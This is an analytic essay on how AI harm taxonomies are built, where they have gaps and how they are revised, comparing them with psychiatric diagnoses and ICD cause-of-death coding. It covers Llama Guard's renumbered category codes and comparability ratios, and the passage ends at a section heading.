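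Leaving Vietnam out of the new name made the diagnosis easier to defend, because psychiatrists could point to similar symptoms after very different events. It also let rape victims and refugees use a category that veterans had fought for. People who want to keep "AI" in the name of a disorder would have to show that delusions developed with a chatbot differ from other delusions in their course or treatment, which the Vanderbilt study doesn't show.

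Post-traumatic stress disorder is unusual in the DSM because its definition includes a cause. A patient must have experienced a traumatic event, which a doctor can often confirm. A long conversation with a chatbot is also easy to confirm, since the logs are saved, but it is much harder to tell whether the conversation caused a patient's delusions. Most people who talk to chatbots for hours don't develop delusions, and some who do were already becoming ill.

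Vietnam veterans and members of the Human Line Project both met for support and gave sympathetic researchers the cases they used to identify symptoms. Such a sample helps describe a harm but is a poor basis for estimating how common it is. A government-commissioned survey in the 1980s estimated that 31% of men who had served in Vietnam had had post-traumatic stress disorder at some point. In 2006, researchers checked the same data against military records, applied a stricter test of impairment, and lowered the estimate to 19%.

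### Gaming disorder and its critics

Gaming disorder is closer to emotional reliance. ICD-11 defines it as a pattern of gaming in which a person loses control over playing, gives it priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally lasts at least 12 months. OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance likewise covers use that displaces relationships and obligations, but sets no minimum duration.

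More than two dozen researchers asked WHO in 2016 to drop its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. They argued that the evidence was poor and that the criteria leaned too heavily on those for drug use and gambling. Thinking about a game all day, for example, is weaker evidence of a disorder than being preoccupied with heroin, because a teenager who does so may just like the game. They also thought heavy gaming was often a way of coping with depression or anxiety, and feared that parents and doctors would treat healthy players as ill. Clinicians who supported the diagnosis replied that patients were already seeking help, particularly in East Asia, and that they were harder to treat or count without a diagnostic code. The World Health Assembly adopted the diagnosis with the rest of ICD-11 in 2019.

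WHO's requirement of serious impairment answers part of the objection, because it excludes happy teenagers who play games, but it doesn't show whether gaming is the illness or a symptom of one. Emotional reliance has the same weakness as a category. People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, and a model that sends them away could leave them with nobody to talk to. OpenAI can avoid some of this problem because it classifies the model's answers, and telling a user she needs no other friends is a bad answer whatever made her lonely.

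### Would a provisional category suit AI harms?

The American Psychiatric Association dealt with gaming differently. In 2013 it put "internet gaming disorder" in a section of the DSM called "conditions for further study". It proposed criteria there so that researchers in different places could study the same thing, but said that clinicians should not use them for diagnosis. The section also includes caffeine use disorder and the diagnosis for young people with mild psychotic symptoms.

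Some conditions on this list become full diagnoses, and others are dropped. Binge-eating disorder and premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual distress, spent almost two decades in the fourth edition's appendix before becoming full diagnoses in 2013. "Self-defeating personality disorder" entered an earlier appendix in 1987 and disappeared in 1994, after critics objected that doctors would use it to blame women for being abused. Provisional status doesn't always stop people from acting on a diagnosis. American regulators approved a drug for premenstrual dysphoric disorder in 2000, when it was still in the appendix.

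A similar list would have helped with emotional reliance. OpenAI named the problem in August 2024 but had no standard test for it until October 2025. A provisional entry could have included a draft definition and a small set of test conversations, with published results but no pass mark. Outside researchers could have compared models and criticised the definition before anyone depended on it. OpenAI's Research Categories are similar, but they cover only harms that could become catastrophic.

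The case for caution is also weaker for AI than for psychiatry. A premature diagnosis can stigmatise a patient or lead to needless medication, whereas a premature test of chatbot answers mostly takes up a developer's time. Caution matters more if the company applies the category to its users. A novelist writing in the voice of a paranoid character, or a believer describing a vision, could have their conversation moved to a more restrictive model because of a provisional "delusion" label. Developers could reasonably test their models with provisional categories but wait for better evidence before using those categories to restrict people.

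The main danger is that a company leaves an awkward harm on the provisional list indefinitely. Internet gaming disorder has been under study since 2013, which is too long a wait for chatbots that may be obsolete within a year. A provisional AI category would need a deadline, perhaps after 12 months, by which the developer must adopt it, drop it or publish a reason for keeping it provisional. Postponing obvious precautions until then would also be a mistake. For example, OpenAI didn't need an agreed definition of mania to teach ChatGPT that a man who hasn't slept for two nights shouldn't drive.

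## Harms that no category catches

OpenAI eventually introduced a standard test for emotional reliance, but many harms never get one. Some are missing from the lists people use, and some are listed but have no test. For others, cases are recorded under "other", where nobody can tell one harm from another.

### Harms without a category

A taxonomy doesn't show which harms it omits, so researchers compare it with other evidence, such as online complaints. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts that described harm from AI and extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems from them. The model merged these into 43,000 and sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing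 taxonomy to start from.

Two of them then compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy, which was built from published classifications. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three: the concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few for the model to give them a category. Because inclusion depended on the number of mentions, the method favoured common complaints over serious ones. User frustration was the largest category, with 45% of posts, and much of it concerned routine faults that a company could fix in its next update.

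Rowe and colleagues also name four harms that they say the MIT taxonomy lacks: unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, the use of people's data for training without their consent, the extra work employees face when managers adopt AI too early, and grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. The claim is too strong for at least the first two. In their own side-by-side comparison, the researchers match both to less specific MIT subdomains, placing gig workers' complaints under inequality and employment quality, and complaints about training data under the devaluation of human effort.

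No category in the comparison covers grief over losing an AI companion. About 8,500 posts described this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance can't detect this harm because these users were upset by the model's removal rather than by anything it wrote.

The Reddit data are rough. Human checkers agreed with only 70% of a sample of the model's AI-harm labels, so well over 100,000 of the 575,000 posts may not belong in the data. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more American than the general public. But the peaks in grief were visible within days, and the computing for the whole study cost only about $3,500. A company that maintains a taxonomy could afford to run such a check every month and have a person read the posts that fit none of its categories.

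Developers' accounts of risk have different gaps. Many developers publish a "model card", a document that describes a model and its limitations. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected the 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in about 53,000 of those the developer had left the template's placeholder text unchanged. The researchers used a language model to sort the risks in the remaining cards into MIT's seven domains, then compared the cards with the MIT repository, which records what researchers worry about, and with 869 cases from the AI Incident Database.

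| MIT domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Of the risks that developers named, 44% concerned discrimination and toxic content and 37% concerned technical failures. These two domains also account for about half of the incidents, so these concerns were warranted. But developers rarely mentioned how other people might misuse their models, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. One video model's card listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which is too vague for a reader to know whether to expect fake dating profiles, investment scams or forged evidence.

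Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot for both developers and researchers. This is convincing for developers but less so for researchers, because the gap between 17% and 22% is small and the incident figures are biased. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news reports, which are more likely to cover a family losing its savings to a deepfake than a slow fall in wages. The figures are also shares of a total, so a wave of reports about scams lowers the percentage for every other harm even if none has become rarer. Rao and colleagues take this problem seriously when they discuss socioeconomic harm, where researchers name far more risks than the incidents would suggest. They defend the researchers' concern as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace.

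### Categories without tests

A regulator can put a harm on a list without anyone having a way to measure it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, along with features of a model that could contribute to them. The researchers used 22 of these features: 13 capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software, and nine tendencies, such as making things up. They took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and had a language model decide which of the 22 features each question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model agreed well with human experts (kappa 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

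More than half of the questions, about 105,000, tested models' tendency to make things up. Another 56,000 tested discriminatory bias. Only 31 questions concerned cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five concerned a model's ability to act without supervision. Five of the 22 features had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and coordination failures between them. Discrimination, which the Code only requires developers to consider, had thousands of times as many questions as some features of the compulsory risks.

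Even the large numbers are partly misleading. Most of the questions on making things up come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where a student's wrong answer would normally count as ignorance rather than making things up. The figure for manipulation, one of the four compulsory risks, is even less informative. Prandi and colleagues report that 88% of all questions bear on it, because they count every question about false statements or bias as relevant. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

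The choice of benchmarks also makes the gaps look larger than they were. The researchers picked six that developers often cited or that seemed promising, and most of these test general knowledge or reasoning. They left out dedicated safety benchmarks such as AIR-Bench, as well as private tests by specialist organisations. The omissions include SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, according to the researchers' own survey of company documents. The study therefore shows that an outsider could not have checked for weapons or cyberattack risks in 2025 with the best-known public benchmarks, not that nobody was testing for them. Some of this gap in public testing is deliberate, because publishing good questions about making a pathogen would itself be dangerous.

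For other harms, the obstacle is that only the developer has the facts. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
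- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, while developers' reports scored less than 1. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers searched for outside studies of each subject and nearly every study they found had something to report, whereas a developer scored zero for any subject it left out. The differences between subjects are more informative. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports (8%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing on them either. These workers may spend their days reading descriptions of child abuse, but prompting a model can't show what they earn or whether they have access to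 a counsellor.

Developers may report less on a harm over time, as they have on environmental impact. Their average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, although the first figure covers only four models. The method had not become harder. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said developers often run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business results or are compulsory.

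Creating a category does little to address harms of this kind unless somebody can also demand the data. A benchmark maker can write new questions about cyberattacks without anyone's permission, but a researcher who wants to know how much electricity a training run used needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

### What a large "other" category can mean

Most classifications of real cases need a residual category, such as "other" or "unspecified", for cases that fit nowhere else. The larger this category gets, the less accurately the other figures show how common each harm is. Suppose an incident tracker files 5% of its cases under fraud, 10% under privacy and 20% under "other". Even if every named label is correct, the true share of fraud could be anything from 5% to 25%, and nobody can tell whether fraud or privacy violations are more common.

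Psychiatrists had this problem with eating disorders. The fourth edition of the DSM, published in 1994, included "not otherwise specified" diagnoses for patients who were clearly ill but did not meet the full criteria for any named disorder. In 2005 Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn reported that about 60% of adult outpatients with eating disorders had this diagnosis. The named categories were so narrow that a woman who was dangerously underweight and terrified of gaining weight did not have anorexia under the manual's rules if she still had regular periods. Fairburn and colleagues later found that patients in the residual category were about as ill as those with bulimia. Researchers had nevertheless hardly studied how to treat them, because studies usually recruited patients by named diagnosis.

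In death statistics, a large residual usually means that information is missing, even if the list of causes is adequate. The ICD has a chapter for symptoms and ill-defined causes, which in its tenth revision included old age. A doctor who is called after a death at home and never treated the person may have nothing more specific to write. Statisticians use the share of such deaths to judge a country's data. In 2005 Colin Mathers and colleagues at the World Health Organization rated death statistics as high quality only if, among other conditions, ill-defined codes made up less than 10% of deaths. They rated the statistics as low quality if the share was more than 20%.

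Between 2000 and 2010, Brazil reduced its share of deaths with no specific cause recorded from roughly one in seven to about one in fourteen, without a new list of diseases. Health workers visited relatives, asked about the dead person's symptoms and searched hospital records, then assigned a specific cause where they could. Such inquiries would not have helped the patients with eating disorders, whose doctors already knew their symptoms in detail.

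It therefore helps to separate cases the list doesn't cover from cases nobody has described well enough. The fifth edition of the DSM did this in 2013 by replacing "not otherwise specified" with two labels. A doctor uses "other specified" to state why the patient fits no named disorder, and "unspecified" when there isn't enough information or the doctor prefers not to give a reason. A large number of "other specified" cases suggests that the manual needs another category or wider criteria. If many cases are "unspecified", doctors may need more time with patients.

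The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database, which opened in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) describes it as the first resource that lets people track and compare platforms' real decisions. The database leaves out the removed content to protect privacy, so outsiders depend heavily on the category the platform chose. Three of the 17 categories are residual. One is for content that no other category captures, another is for illegal content of an unspecified type, and the third, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", overlaps with all the others.

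Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, cite an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that more than 99.8% of statements refer to the platform's own terms rather than a law. They treat this as the share of decisions in the catch-all category, which seems to be a mistake. The database records the ground for a decision (law or contract) separately from its category, so a platform can remove a post under its own terms and still label it "self-harm". The 99.8% therefore shows that platforms prefer to enforce their own rules, not that they avoid the specific categories.

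Ranucci and colleagues then tested the categories on the platforms' rules instead of their decisions. They had a language model assign the 17 categories to passages in 447 policy documents from 31 services. The catch-all received 21.4% of the labels, more than any other category. This figure is also weak, because when one of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, she agreed with only 12% of the model's uses of the catch-all.

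Their best evidence comes from the official list. The catch-all has subcategories that include age restrictions and goods the platform does not allow, although main categories already cover the protection of minors and unsafe or prohibited products. Anything a platform's terms prohibit also violates those terms, so a moderator who removes an advertisement for a banned knife can truthfully choose either the catch-all or the category for prohibited products. A company that fears a regulator may think the vaguer label is safer. The model used the other two residual categories only 36 times in total, so the problem seems to be the catch-all's wording rather than residual categories in general.

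A list without a residual category isn't better, because cases that don't fit get put in other categories. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks using an older taxonomy from DeepMind, which has no category for a model's technical failures. The risks that didn't fit ended up under "representation and toxicity", which made up more than 62% of all risks, compared with 44% for the similar domain in the MIT taxonomy. A reader who saw only the 62% figure might conclude that developers are concerned almost entirely with bias. A large "other" category would at least have shown that the list fitted badly.

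Safety benchmarks don't encounter uncategorized harms because they test only prompts written for a named hazard. MLCommons therefore needs no "other" grade for AILuminate, but it also can't learn from the results whether its list of twelve hazards is missing one. Incident databases and moderation teams can more easily find missing categories because they receive cases that nobody planned for. They could publish the share of cases that fit no category, as statistics offices do for deaths, and regularly review those cases for common patterns.

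### Harms too diffuse to count one by one

Some harms are hard to find with benchmarks, which score single answers or conversations, or in incident databases, which record events. Suppose a publisher starts using a language model for first drafts of its translations and, over three years, doesn't replace the translators who leave. Every translation may be good. Nobody has been dismissed, so there is no news report to file, but young translators can no longer find work. If a thousand publishers do the same, the occupation shrinks and no incident is recorded.

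Damage to shared knowledge can build up in a similar way. If search results fill with AI-written pages that are each roughly correct, a moderation classifier has nothing to flag. But readers take longer to find someone with first-hand knowledge, and people who have that knowledge lose the audience that made writing worthwhile. The MIT taxonomy does have subdomains for both declining employment quality and pollution of the information ecosystem. Reddit users also complained about both job losses and floods of low-quality AI content.

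*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, shows how hard such harms are to record, using the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many fell into debt and some lost their children to foster care. The database's editors could not establish exactly when the faulty algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, if it has. They also had to decide whether to record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. They recorded it as one, so a count of incidents gives it the same weight as Facebook's mistranslation of a post about the Thai king's birthday.

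Unlike the Dutch case, another entry has no identified victims. It concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether any individual viewer suffered harm, and say that the case counts only if polarised politics is a harm to society in itself. They include such cases but consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse. Saying that an AI system caused a harm implies that the harm would not have happened without it. A court can sometimes establish this for one person, but no one can test it for an election, which can't be rerun without YouTube.

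*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that because people under-report harm from AI, the number of incidents in a database is a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This works fairly well for deepfake scams, but for diffuse harms the lower bound may be too far below the true figure to be useful.

Air pollution shows how far population estimates of harm can exceed recorded cases. In 2020 a London coroner ruled that it had contributed to the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma. Hers was the first death in Britain to have air pollution officially recorded as a cause. At the time, health authorities estimated that long-term exposure shortened lives in Britain by the equivalent of roughly 30,000 deaths a year. Epidemiologists produce such estimates by comparing death rates in places with cleaner and dirtier air,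 after allowing for differences such as smoking and income, rather than by counting death certificates.

Economists could study translators in much the same way, by comparing employment in occupations that use AI heavily with employment in similar ones that don't. The results would be uncertain, because a recession or a change in trade could affect the same occupations, but they would be more informative than a count of news stories. A taxonomy could state what kind of evidence can measure each harm, so that nobody reads a low number of incidents under "employment" as good news.

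Researchers who study gaps in evaluation often leave these harms out too. The taxonomy that Reuel and colleagues used has a second part on people and society, which covers trust, inequality, the concentration of authority and effects on work. They excluded it because such effects depend on how people use a model after its release. That was reasonable for a study of developers' reports, but it means a developer could have received full marks on all seven subjects even if nobody had examined how its model affected the labour market.

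### Whether general categories can capture context and power

Some critics doubt that better categories would solve these problems. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general list of harms misrepresents how harm occurs. A model does damage only when particular people use it in a particular place, so the same system may be harmful in one school but not in another. A list drawn up in advance can't describe all these settings, so it steers evaluators towards whatever they can test on the model alone. Berman and colleagues point out that researchers have written separate taxonomies for language models, image generators and speech generators, as though the technology were the main cause of harm. Researchers could equally write them for settings such as hospitals, courts and schools.

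Berman and colleagues also argue that some harms cannot be measured on a common scale. A list that puts "unequal performance" next to "privacy" encourages the developer to trade one against the other. When a model works badly in an Indigenous language, an evaluator sees a disparity, and the obvious remedy is to collect more recordings and texts. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their language data, so that they can pass on cultural knowledge in their own way, than about having a better chatbot. Raising the model's score could therefore leave them worse off. Berman and colleagues think the community should make this decision, because a developer has neither the knowledge nor the standing to do so.

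Finally, they argue that whoever writes the list has the power to decide which complaints count as legitimate, and that this choice becomes harder to challenge once the list is a standard. They compare this with environmental policy, where the dominance of cost-benefit analysis has led officials to express the value of nature in money. They would start with lasting institutions that represent the people affected, and use taxonomies only to aid those institutions.

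One reply is that comparison requires shared categories. Reuel and colleagues found that existing taxonomies differed so much in scope and terminology that comparing models was difficult, and had to choose one before they could score 186 reports. Rao and colleagues want a common format for describing risks, so that developers, auditors and users can combine their information. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), an early paper on the AI Incident Database, goes too far when it claims that once people list and share bad outcomes, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms". A company can ignore a public list, and a list doesn't help with harms that aren't on it. But the Dutch parents would have found it harder to prove discrimination if each had known only about their own case.

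Shared lists have also provided some of the best evidence that certain harms are neglected. Prandi and colleagues found that six benchmarks had no questions about evading human oversight, which they could show only because the EU had written that phrase down. A critic who wants developers to pay attention to content moderators can cite the 8% figure, which exists because somebody made moderators' working conditions a category.

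Berman and colleagues' account of what happens next is better supported. The coverage studies confirm that evaluators favour whatever they can test on a model by itself. Reuel and colleagues, for example, left out effects on society. A list of harms also can't settle how much weight each one deserves. An evaluator can use a list to notice that a model performs badly in Māori, but can't infer from the score that the developer should collect more data.

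Berman and colleagues concede that taxonomies can be useful inputs to governance, and they leave the practical details of their alternative to later work. One workable arrangement is a short common list that each sector or community can extend. Ranucci and colleagues propose something similar for the EU's database, with shared categories for every platform and additional ones for marketplaces, encyclopedias and other types of service. The ICD already works roughly this way. The United States and Australia have each added their own detailed codes for hospital use, and both still report causes of death to the World Health Organization under the international codes. This arrangement would let a Māori organisation record the loss of control over language data as a separate harm, but stopping a developer from collecting the data would still take a law or a contract.

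## Changing a list that others already use

A harm list becomes harder to change as more people use it. Annotators label examples with its categories, engineers train classifiers on those examples, and other companies write software that responds to the classifiers' output. Lawyers and legislators refer to harm categories in contracts and laws. If someone moves the border between hate and harassment, even for a good reason, all these people have to check whether their work still matches the list.

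Even one company's lists can become inconsistent. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 language model incorporates an acceptable-use policy that forbids using the model for discrimination in employment. Llama Guard 2, the moderation classifier that Meta released at the same time, has no category for this. Meta could retrain the classifier to add one, but changing the licence would be more awkward because companies have already agreed to its terms.

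Changing a list takes much more time and work in medicine. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports that a team that included epidemiologists, statisticians and programmers needed over seven years to prepare American death statistics for the switch to ICD-10 in 1999. American hospitals started billing with it only in October 2015, because they and insurers had to rebuild their payment systems and the government kept postponing the deadline.

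### From the MLCommons hazards to Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a family of moderation classifiers that developers can download and run. The classifier reads a user's message or a model's answer and returns "safe" or "unsafe". For unsafe text, it adds a code for each category violated, such as S10. The first version, released in December 2023, used six categories that Meta had defined itself, including one that combined violence and hate.

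For Llama Guard 2 in April 2024, Meta adopted the hazard list from version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, hoping to encourage other companies to use the same standard. It took 11 of the 13 hazards, leaving out elections and defamation because a classifier can't judge these without up-to-date facts. Meta reused its old training examples but had them relabeled. The old labels couldn't be converted directly, because "violence and hate" covered both death threats and racial slurs.

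Llama Guard 3 followed in July 2024. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes 14 categories, made up of all 13 MLCommons hazards plus one of Meta's own, "code interpreter abuse", which covers attempts to attack the tool that lets a chatbot run programs. Meta put defamation fifth on the list, so seven categories moved down a place and got new codes. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, kept the same codes as version 3.

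| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) and Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent crimes | Violent crimes |
| S2 | Nonviolent crimes | Nonviolent crimes |
| S3 | Sex-related crimes | Sex-related crimes |
| S4 | Child sexual exploitation | Child sexual exploitation |
| S5 | Specialised advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialised advice |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
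| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Suicide and self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Suicide and self-harm |
| S12 | Not used | Sexual content |
| S13 | Not used | Elections |
| S14 | Not used | Code interpreter abuse |

Two other third-generation models, a small one described in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* and one for images described in Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, have only 13 categories. A developer therefore needs to know the exact model, not just its version number, to tell which codes it can return.

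A code's meaning also depends on which of Meta's documents a developer reads. The Llama Guard 4 model card, reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, limits S10 to responses that demean or dehumanise people for characteristics such as race or religion. The description in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which developers can paste into their instructions to the classifier, is longer and also covers content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". A joke about Scots being mean with money might violate only the longer description. Developers can also rewrite the descriptions, so two companies that both report a rate for S10 may be counting different things.

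By the time Meta released Llama Guard 4, MLCommons had merged elections into specialised advice in its own benchmark, but Meta's classifier still had a separate code for elections. "The MLCommons taxonomy" can therefore mean either list. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* attributes all 14 categories to MLCommons, including the one that Meta invented. Mozilla.ai makes software that lets developers call several classifiers in the same way, so its readers may never see Meta's original card.

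### What a reused code breaks

Suppose a company checks every post on its forum for teenagers with Llama Guard 2. If the classifier returns S10, the code for suicide and self-harm, the forum's software shows the writer the number of a crisis line. If it returns S11, the code for sexual content, the software deletes the post and sends the writer a warning about sexual content. An engineer then installs Llama Guard 3, which uses S10 for hate and S11 for suicide and self-harm, without changing these rules. The software now shows the crisis line number to someone who posts racist abuse, and when a girl writes that she wants to kill herself, it deletes her post and sends her the warning about sexual content.

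The software reports no error, because S10 and S11 are valid codes in both versions. Changing every code would have been safer, because the software would then have received codes it had no rule for, and an engineer would probably have noticed. The monthly statistics are also wrong, because a chart of S10 shows self-harm up to the day of the upgrade and hate afterwards. An analyst who sees the line jump might look for the cause in the teenagers' behaviour.

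Meta calls Llama Guard 4 a "drop-in replacement" for two of the version 3 models. That is fair as far as the category codes are concerned, since none of them changed meaning. Meta did not say the same about replacing version 2 with version 3, but a developer who assumes it is true will see no warning in the output.

Meta could have avoided the problem by putting defamation at the end of the list, or by using a new letter for the new version. Users can protect themselves by storing the category's name and the model's version with every result. The ICD mostly avoided such confusion between its ninth and tenth revisions because its codes changed from numbers to a letter followed by numbers. Alzheimer's disease, for example, went from 331.0 to G30. But ICD-9 had some supplementary codes beginning with V, and ICD-10 used the same letter for transport accidents. V10 used to mean a history of cancer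 and now means a cyclist's collision with a pedestrian or an animal. This did little damage to death statistics, which didn't use the old V codes as causes of death, but it could mislead anyone who merges hospital records without checking their dates.

### How health statisticians connect old and new figures

Health statisticians move to a new list on a timetable. The United States used each of the first nine revisions of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for between nine and 20 years, and switched to the tenth for all deaths from the start of 1999. Anyone who sees a sudden change in that year knows to check the classification first. For ICD-11, WHO schedules changes by how much disruption they cause. It publishes changes that affect international statistics only every five years and more detailed ones every year, and it can add search terms to the index at any time. The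 maker of an AI harm list could similarly clarify examples whenever necessary but change the main categories only on a date announced in advance.

The next step is a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of the old version to those of the new one. The standard American table of causes of death had 72 categories under ICD-9 and 113 under ICD-10. The old table combined accidents with the adverse effects of medical treatment, while the new one separated them. Comparing the two accident figures directly would have made accidents seem to fall, because some deaths had moved to another row. Anderson and colleagues therefore assigned matching ICD-9 codes to the 113 new causes. Some causes, such as unspecified acute infections of the lower airways, had no match, and Miniño and Anderson mark these with dashes in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*.

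A crosswalk shows which categories correspond, but not how many cases will change category. The number of deaths assigned to Alzheimer's disease rose by more than half under the new code, even though the crosswalk matches that code to a single old one.

Statisticians measure how many cases move by classifying the same cases under both versions, a method called double coding. American statisticians recoded the deaths of 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, under ICD-10. Software coded most of the records but rejected about 20%, including many that involved rare causes, maternal deaths or complications of surgery. When Anderson and colleagues published their preliminary results, coders had processed only 13,703 of the more than 450,000 rejected records by hand. Those results covered 80% of the year's deaths and left out most of the difficult ones. The final file has both codes for all but 0.9%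 of the 2.3 million records. Some of the rest are missing because the original computer files were lost.

The last step is to calculate a comparability ratio for each category:

comparability ratio = cases in the category under the new version / cases in the category under the old version

Both counts come from the same set of cases, so a change in the number of deaths can't affect the ratio. A ratio of 1 means the category is the same size under both versions. The final figures in this table are from *Comparability ratio* (2026), a reference page from the CDC, the American public health agency.

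| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 1.5812 | Looser requirements for the diagnosis |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.6974 | Broader rule about consequences of other illnesses |
| Kidney disease | 1.2320 | 1.2555 | End-stage disease moved into the category |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | 1.0093 | Gains and losses nearly cancelled out |

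Under ICD-9, a death counted as Alzheimer's disease only if the doctor had made a definite diagnosis. "Alzheimer's-type dementia" counted as presenile dementia. ICD-10 accepted any mention of Alzheimer's, which moved more than 10,000 of the 1996 deaths in the preliminary sample into the Alzheimer's category.

Recorded pneumonia deaths fell for another reason. Many people who have had a stroke or have cancer develop pneumonia shortly before they die, and a coder has to choose one underlying cause from everything on the certificate. ICD-10's rules required coders to treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more illnesses, so they chose the stroke or the cancer more often. Comparing only the definitions in the two versions would not have revealed the cause of the 30% fall. Similarly, if annotators using an AI harm list must choose one category per conversation, a new instruction to prefer "violent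 crimes" over "hate" lowers the hate figure even though both definitions stay the same.

To use the ratio, a statistician multiplies the old figure by it. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* does this for septicaemia, a severe blood infection whose national ratio is about 1.19. The adjusted number of deaths for 1998 is 379, compared with 376 recorded in 1999. The unadjusted 1998 figure must have been about 317, so without the ratio, deaths from septicaemia in the state would have seemed to rise by 19%.

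The ratio gives only the net effect, so a ratio near 1 can hide large movements in both directions, as it does for cancer. CDC warns against applying it to separate age groups, races or sexes, whose mix of causes may differ from the average. The ratio can also go out of date. The one for Alzheimer's disease was based on deaths from 1996 and was too small by 1999. Between 1996 and 1998, American doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more and more certificates, and deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. Nearly all of these would have counted as Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 if they had used deaths from 1998, and might have reached 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

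### A comparability ratio for chatbot conversations

A company that moderates a chatbot could use the same method. Suppose it has stored 10,000 chats from December and plans to widen its definition of self-harm in January to include disordered eating. Labellers review the chats once under each definition and find 200 cases under the old one and 260 under the new one, so the comparability ratio is 260 / 200, or 1.3. If the reported rate rises from 2.0% in December to 2.6% in January, the new definition alone could explain the rise. If the January rate is 3.0%, the company should compare it with an adjusted December rate of 2.6%, which gives a rise of 0.4 percentage points instead of a full point.

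The totals don't show which chats entered or left the category. The new definition might keep 180 of the original 200 cases, drop 20 and add 80. The 20 dropped chats would be worth reading, because a company that meant only to widen the category may have excluded something by accident.

The ratio may also differ between groups of users. If teenagers account for 60 cases under the old definition and 100 under the new one, while adults account for 140 and 160, the ratio is about 1.67 for teenagers and 1.14 for adults. A company that applied the overall ratio to teenagers would expect 78 cases under the new definition and mistake the other 22 for a real increase. Adding disordered eating to a category could easily have this effect.

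The company has more to work with than a statistics office, because it has the conversation itself rather than a few lines on a death certificate. But many companies delete chats after a fixed period for privacy reasons, so they would have to set aside a sample with users' names removed. They would also have to do the double coding close to the date of the change, since the way people write about self-harm probably changes faster than the way doctors fill in certificates.

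### How incident trackers add and change categories

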